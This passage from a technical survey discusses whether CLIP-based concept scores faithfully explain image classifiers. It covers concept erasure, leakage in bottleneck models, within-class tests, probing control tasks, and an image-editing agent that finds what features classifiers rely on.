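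*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies this problem for medical images, where hospitals may want to share embeddings without revealing private details. It proves that if a concept and a class are associated, an embedding that retains any linear information about the class can't hide the concept both in the dataset as a whole and within each class. LEACE hides it only in the dataset as a whole. After LEACE erased chest tubes from embeddings of chest X-rays, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and the embeddings were less useful for diagnosis because LEACE had removed some of that information too. Linear classifiers recovered most of the lost accuracy with a variant that removes the difference, within each class, between the average embeddings of images with and without the concept. For the cars, this variant would compare the 90 with visible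 wheels to the 10 without.

*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) proposes a different way to protect related concepts. It estimates where natural embeddings lie and restricts edits to that region, which could also prevent the unrealistic embeddings that Ortho may produce.

Canizales and colleagues also tested their contrastive explanations by editing the pictures. They used an image generator to remove the sea and freight from pictures of ships, "racks" and wildlife from deer, drivers and parking lots from cars, and marshes and aquariums from frogs. Erasing these pairs of concepts from the embeddings had changed the predictions, but editing the pictures left 96% of them unchanged. The concept scores for the removed objects also stayed positive, so the researchers conclude that the encoder infers concepts such as the sea from the rest of the picture.

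That would reconcile the two results, but it would also change what the explanation means. If a ship on a white background still has a positive score for "sea", erasing that concept may have removed something about the ship itself. The contrastive explanation {sea, freight} then can't be used to infer what the model would predict if the ship were on land, which someone looking for a spurious feature wants to know.

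An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the sea had no influence, since the class score may have fallen without another class overtaking it. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures this fall by subtracting the edited picture's class score from the original's. In one example from CounTEX, a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and the explanation was that the picture needed more "water" and less "field". When the researchers replaced the background with water, the classifier recognized the hippopotamus.

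## Whether concept scores describe the classifier or CLIP

Canizales and colleagues attributed the "sea" scores of their edited ship pictures to the classifier's encoder. But CLIP may also associate ships with the sea, or the aligner may have learned that the two usually occur together. In those cases, the score describes CLIP or the aligner's training pictures, and the classifier may have no information about the sea.

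### Scores for things that are not in the picture

In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP without a separate classifier or aligner. They chose concepts that usually go with one class and never with another, such as a part of an animal, and compared CLIP's average score for the concept in three groups of pictures. The pictures came from ImageNet, CUB (200 bird species) and MonumAI (monuments in four architectural styles).

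| Dataset | Class with the concept, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

On ImageNet, switching from images of the other class to images of the right one raised the concept score by 4.36, even though the concept wasn't visible in either set. Making the concept visible added only 0.17, so about 96% of the total difference came from the class. In 40% to 50% of the comparisons, the images without the visible concept had the higher average score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

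The test is somewhat biased against CLIP because pictures in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that close-ups tend to raise the score. For example, in a portrait of a fox, the tail is out of view but the fox fills the frame.

They also tried to repair the scores by splitting CLIP's score among the image patches and the attention heads, the components of a vision transformer that combine information from different patches. Their method then gives more weight to heads whose activity overlaps with outlines people drew of the concept. On ImageNet, the AUROC for telling visible from missing concepts within a class rose from 0.495 to 0.596, which is still poor. A concept bottleneck model was 72.80% accurate with the new scores and 73.55% with the ordinary ones, so accuracy gives little indication of whether the scores track what is visible.

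*CHOQOLATE*, by Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), calls the underlying problem concept unfaithfulness, meaning that individual scores do not reliably measure the concepts they are named after. In a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so "tail" scores high even for pictures that show only a cat's face. The method merges correlated concepts into a few groups, eight in most of the experiments. A group describes what CLIP measures more accurately, but someone debugging a classifier can no longer tell which concept in the group matters.

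Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. For a picture that CLIP classified as "sea", the ten most important concepts included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", although neither was visible. For the cardinal, a red bird, they included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. Some of this may come from the method's formula for a concept's contribution:

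contribution = (image's score for the concept) × (class name's score for the concept)

Suppose "hammock" scores 0.2 for the picture and 0.3 for the word "sea", while "waves" scores 0.25 and 0.2. Multiplying each pair gives a contribution of 0.06 for the hammock and 0.05 for the waves, even though the picture fits the waves better. The contributions add up to the class score, so the explanation is faithful to the model. But it is wrong about the picture and will mislead someone who reads it as a list of visible things.

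### Phrases, patches and newer models

CLIP also makes mistakes with language. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man" get almost the same similarity to a picture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) said that CLIP treats a caption like a bag of words. This matters little for a concept such as "wheels", but a phrase like "red face" could score high for a red bird with a gray face. Bhalla and colleagues found a similarity of 0.87 between a concept and its negation, so negated concepts are no more reliable. Writing in a picture can also override the object, as it did in 21 of the failures that Dreyer and colleagues collected.

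With both CLIP and newer models of its type, concept maps often highlight the background more than the object. Researchers often make these maps by comparing the embedding of each image patch with the text. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) counted how often the patches on the object had a higher average score for its class than the patches in the background. This happened in more than 90% of pictures for most ordinary vision transformers, but in only 2% to 4% for the original CLIP models, so a CLIP map for "elephant" would usually highlight the background more than the elephant. The figure was 22.5% for a SigLIP model, which learns from each image-text pair separately instead of comparing all the pairs in a batch.

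More data and training made the maps worse. In one size of OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, the figure fell from 13.8% for the model with the least to 2.2% for the model with the most. The score for a whole picture can still be right when its patch scores are wrong. Ozdemir and colleagues got a good map for one bird species, where the patch with the highest score for "a blue-gray body" lay on the bird in 96.7% of pictures. But they used a convolutional version of CLIP, while Schaffer and colleagues tested only transformers.

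### CLIP as a substitute for human labelers

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared concept labels from CLIP and two other models with human labels. The other two were Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase, and LLaVA, a generative vision-language model that they asked whether each concept was present. The images were simple computer drawings (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA) and birds (CUB).

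| Precision / recall | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did badly on the drawings, probably because such pictures are rare in their training data. The bird results are stronger evidence against CLIP, since the other two models labeled the same pictures much more accurately. CLIP's trouble with specialist subjects may also explain the "fairy" in satellite pictures of crops and the "tattoo" that turned out to be surgical ink.

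A bottleneck model trained on CLIP's scores can predict well even when its concepts are poor. On one task, deciding whether a drawing showed a red pill, such a model reached an F1 of 0.96. Debole and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.31 for its concepts, which would be worse than guessing. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports 0.72 for the same method on the same dataset, with the same F1 for the class. The 0.72 seems more plausible, but both figures are far below the 0.99 of a model trained on human concept labels.

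A model can predict the red pill from bad concepts because of leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept does not contain. To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues started with the concepts least related to the class and checked how much better the model's scores for them predicted the class than their true labels did. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the drawings was 0.64 and 0.81 for the two methods based on CLIP's scores, and 0.18 with human labels. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a bottleneck built on CLIP's scores also used irrelevant concepts to predict the class.

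A few human labels help a lot. In *Concepts Worth Having*, a model with only 0.71% of the human supervision reached an AUROC of 0.92 for the concepts in the drawings. Another option is to replace CLIP's scores. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* fine-tunes generative vision-language models to describe the concepts in a picture, and reports concept accuracy competitive with that of other bottleneck models.

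### How an aligner can invent a concept

Even if CLIP made no mistakes, the aligner could still invent concepts, as it did for the encoder that gave every ship the same embedding. Suppose an encoder stores a single number z, which is 1 for trucks and 0 for everything else. The training pictures are 100 trucks, 95 of them with visible wheels, and 100 dogs. To give CLIP every advantage, let its number for "wheels", t, be exactly 1 when wheels are visible and 0 when they are not. The aligner wz + b then minimizes

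Σ over trucks (w + b − t_i)² + Σ over dogs (b − t_i)²

The sum over dogs is smallest when b is 0. The sum over trucks is smallest when w + b equals the average of t among the trucks, which is 0.95. Every truck therefore gets a wheels score of 0.95, including the five whose wheels are not visible. The same calculation for "ears" gives every truck a score of 0. The predicate wheels > ears holds for all 100 trucks, although the encoder does not represent wheels.

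The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The aligner's squared errors for "wheels" add up to 4.75, compared with a total variation of 49.9, so R² is 0.90. A random picture with wheels would score higher than a random picture without them 98% of the time, counting ties as half. Both figures are better than the real ones for ResNet18 and ResNet50.

One can estimate how close a real encoder comes to this extreme without concept labels by predicting each picture's CLIP embedding as the average embedding for its class and computing R². If the result were close to the 0.786 that Mangal and colleagues measured for ResNet18's aligner, most of what the aligner transfers would be class information.

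### Comparing pictures within one class

To find out whether a particular concept survives, one has to hold the class constant. Let s be the concept score and a the human label, 1 if the concept is visible and 0 if it is not. Their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, splits into two parts:

cov(s, a) = average covariance within the classes + covariance of the class averages

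In the truck example, the first part is zero, because all trucks have the same score. The whole association comes from the second part, since trucks have both a higher score and more wheels than dogs. The test therefore uses only pictures from one class k:

D_k = average score with the concept − average score without it

For the toy encoder, D is 0 and the AUROC among trucks is 0.5. Shuffling the labels within the class many times shows how large a difference would arise by chance.

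A result near zero may mean either that the encoder has lost the concept or that CLIP's own scores fail to separate the pictures, as Kazmierczak and colleagues found. Running the test on CLIP's embeddings as well would help to distinguish these explanations, as would training a linear classifier directly on the encoder's embeddings to detect visible wheels in pictures of trucks. A positive result could also mislead, because wheels may be hidden mostly in pictures taken from the front, and the encoder may have stored only the camera angle.

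RIVAL10 has the necessary labels, but they may not be accurate enough. If 95% of its 502 test trucks showed wheels, about 477 would have them and 25 would not. The labelers missed about a sixth of the attributes present. If that rate applied to wheels, 76 trucks with wheels would be wrongly grouped with the 25 without, and even a perfect wheel detector would get an AUROC of only about 0.62. Before using the labels, someone would have to check the hundred or so trucks not marked as having wheels, which is a small job.

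Published checks of aligned classifiers mostly compare classes, as Mangal and colleagues did with their predicates. Hu and colleagues used RIVAL10's labels only to decide which concepts were relevant to each class. Moayeri and colleagues reported an AUROC for ResNet50 over pictures of all ten classes together, so part of it may come from recognizing the class. In medicine, He and colleagues looked within a diagnosis in their chest tube test, but without CLIP's text vectors.

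### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models ran into the same problem earlier. They train probes, small models that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from an embedding. A probe can succeed by memorizing which words are usually nouns, even if the embedding identifies the word but contains no other information about grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Only memorizing can solve this control task. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity:

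| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but far better at memorizing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task, because, unlike a real language task, it is best solved by pure memorization.

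For concept scores, the class takes the place of the word. One could assign each class a random yes or no for an invented concept and measure how well an affine map learns these labels from the embeddings. Shuffling the real concept labels within each class is a stricter comparison. The objection about memorizing is weaker there, because memorizing shuffled labels doesn't help on new images.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control for probes on language models. The probes predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when it is patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than probes trained on labels shuffled within each position, by an average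 of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

### Concepts that are harder to recognize than the class

Concept-based methods had related problems before CLIP. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labeled pictures. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. They also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

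Explanations that use CLIP still depend on the choice of pictures, because the pictures are used to fit the aligner and compute the averages for mean-centering. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend pictures similar to the classifier's training pictures.

Their second finding bears directly on the truck example. An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network recognizes the fixtures first. To test this, they trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the embeddings of a ResNet18 and compared them with the scene classifier, using a measure of precision that corrects for how common each concept is:

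| Class or concept | Normalized average precision |
|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3% |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |

The bathroom class was easier to recognize than any of the concepts in it. Across all scenes, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes. For birds, the medians were 2.3% and 65.9%. A network could still use a concept that a linear classifier has trouble detecting. But when the class is much easier to detect than the concept, a high concept score is more likely to result from the class than the other way around.

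### Simple maps, human labels and planted faults

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes memorized much less than neural networks, which supports the usual reason for keeping the map affine. But simplicity doesn't help with the truck example, where the map is affine and has only one weight. With ten classes and an embedding of 512 numbers, an affine map can generally send the ten class averages to any ten points, so it can attach a typical list of concepts to each class.

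Agreement with human labels is stronger evidence if it holds among images of the same class. But human labels miss many concepts when people work from a long list. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants recognized 72% of the concepts present in a picture when the list had 8 entries, and 57% when it had 32. Any score compared with such labels will therefore look less accurate than it is.

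Tests with planted faults, such as the secret triggers and the biased X-ray network that Nicolson and colleagues used, don't need concept labels because the researchers already know what the model relies on. A method that only repeated CLIP's associations would be unlikely to link carrots to drums. But these tests favor strong, simple faults, and they validate only the method that finds them, so success with a derivative, which includes the classifier's head, doesn't validate a ranking by similarity.

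The planted fault also has to be independent of CLIP. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces 130 artificial models with known faults, such as a bird detector that prefers beaches. Each combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers its score when the attribute is missing. For most attributes, the attribute detector is SigLIP. The bird detector therefore relies on whatever SigLIP scores as a beach, which would give an unfair advantage to a method that reads concepts with a similar model, such as CLIP.

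### Changing the picture

Li and colleagues' own method does not have this advantage, because it changes pictures and observes the classifier's output. It uses no aligner and no concept vectors. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acts as an agent that investigates one class at a time:

1. The agent looks at pictures that score high for the class and proposes an attribute that the model may rely on.
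2. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones, for example by changing the color of a suit, and records the scores.
3. Once it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures. Both sets show the object, but only one has the attribute.
4. An image generator produces the pictures. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again.

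The agent may take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. On the artificial models with strong faults, GPT-4 judged the agent's description closer to the truth than a competing method's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that would indicate a tie.

The agent also examined two ordinary models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. It found that YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favored cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. CLIP recognizes teachers partly by the classroom and scientists by a traditional laboratory, so a concept score for "teacher" will partly measure whether the picture shows a classroom.

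Changing the picture can also reveal that a classifier relies on a concept when no test of the embedding can. For example, an encoder may use the wheels to recognize a truck but store only "truck or not" in its embedding. Among correctly recognized trucks, the embedding would then contain no information about the wheels, so the within-class test would find nothing. But if painting out the wheels changed the prediction, this would show that the classifier relies on them.

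Combinations of attributes are harder to find this way. Li and colleagues built ten more models that depend on two attributes, such as a bench detector that relies on wood and a beach. When a model required both attributes, the agent identified both in four of five cases. When either one was enough, the agent identified both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Erasing several concepts from the embedding at once can reveal such pairs.

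The generated pictures can introduce errors. The two sets in the final check are separate pictures, not edited copies of the same ones, so the teachers shown outside a classroom may also differ in age or clothing from those shown inside one. Li and colleagues add that the image generator may be unable to depict rare subjects, and that the agent's expectations limit what it tests. The agent did worse on models whose faults contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds only when men wear the apron.
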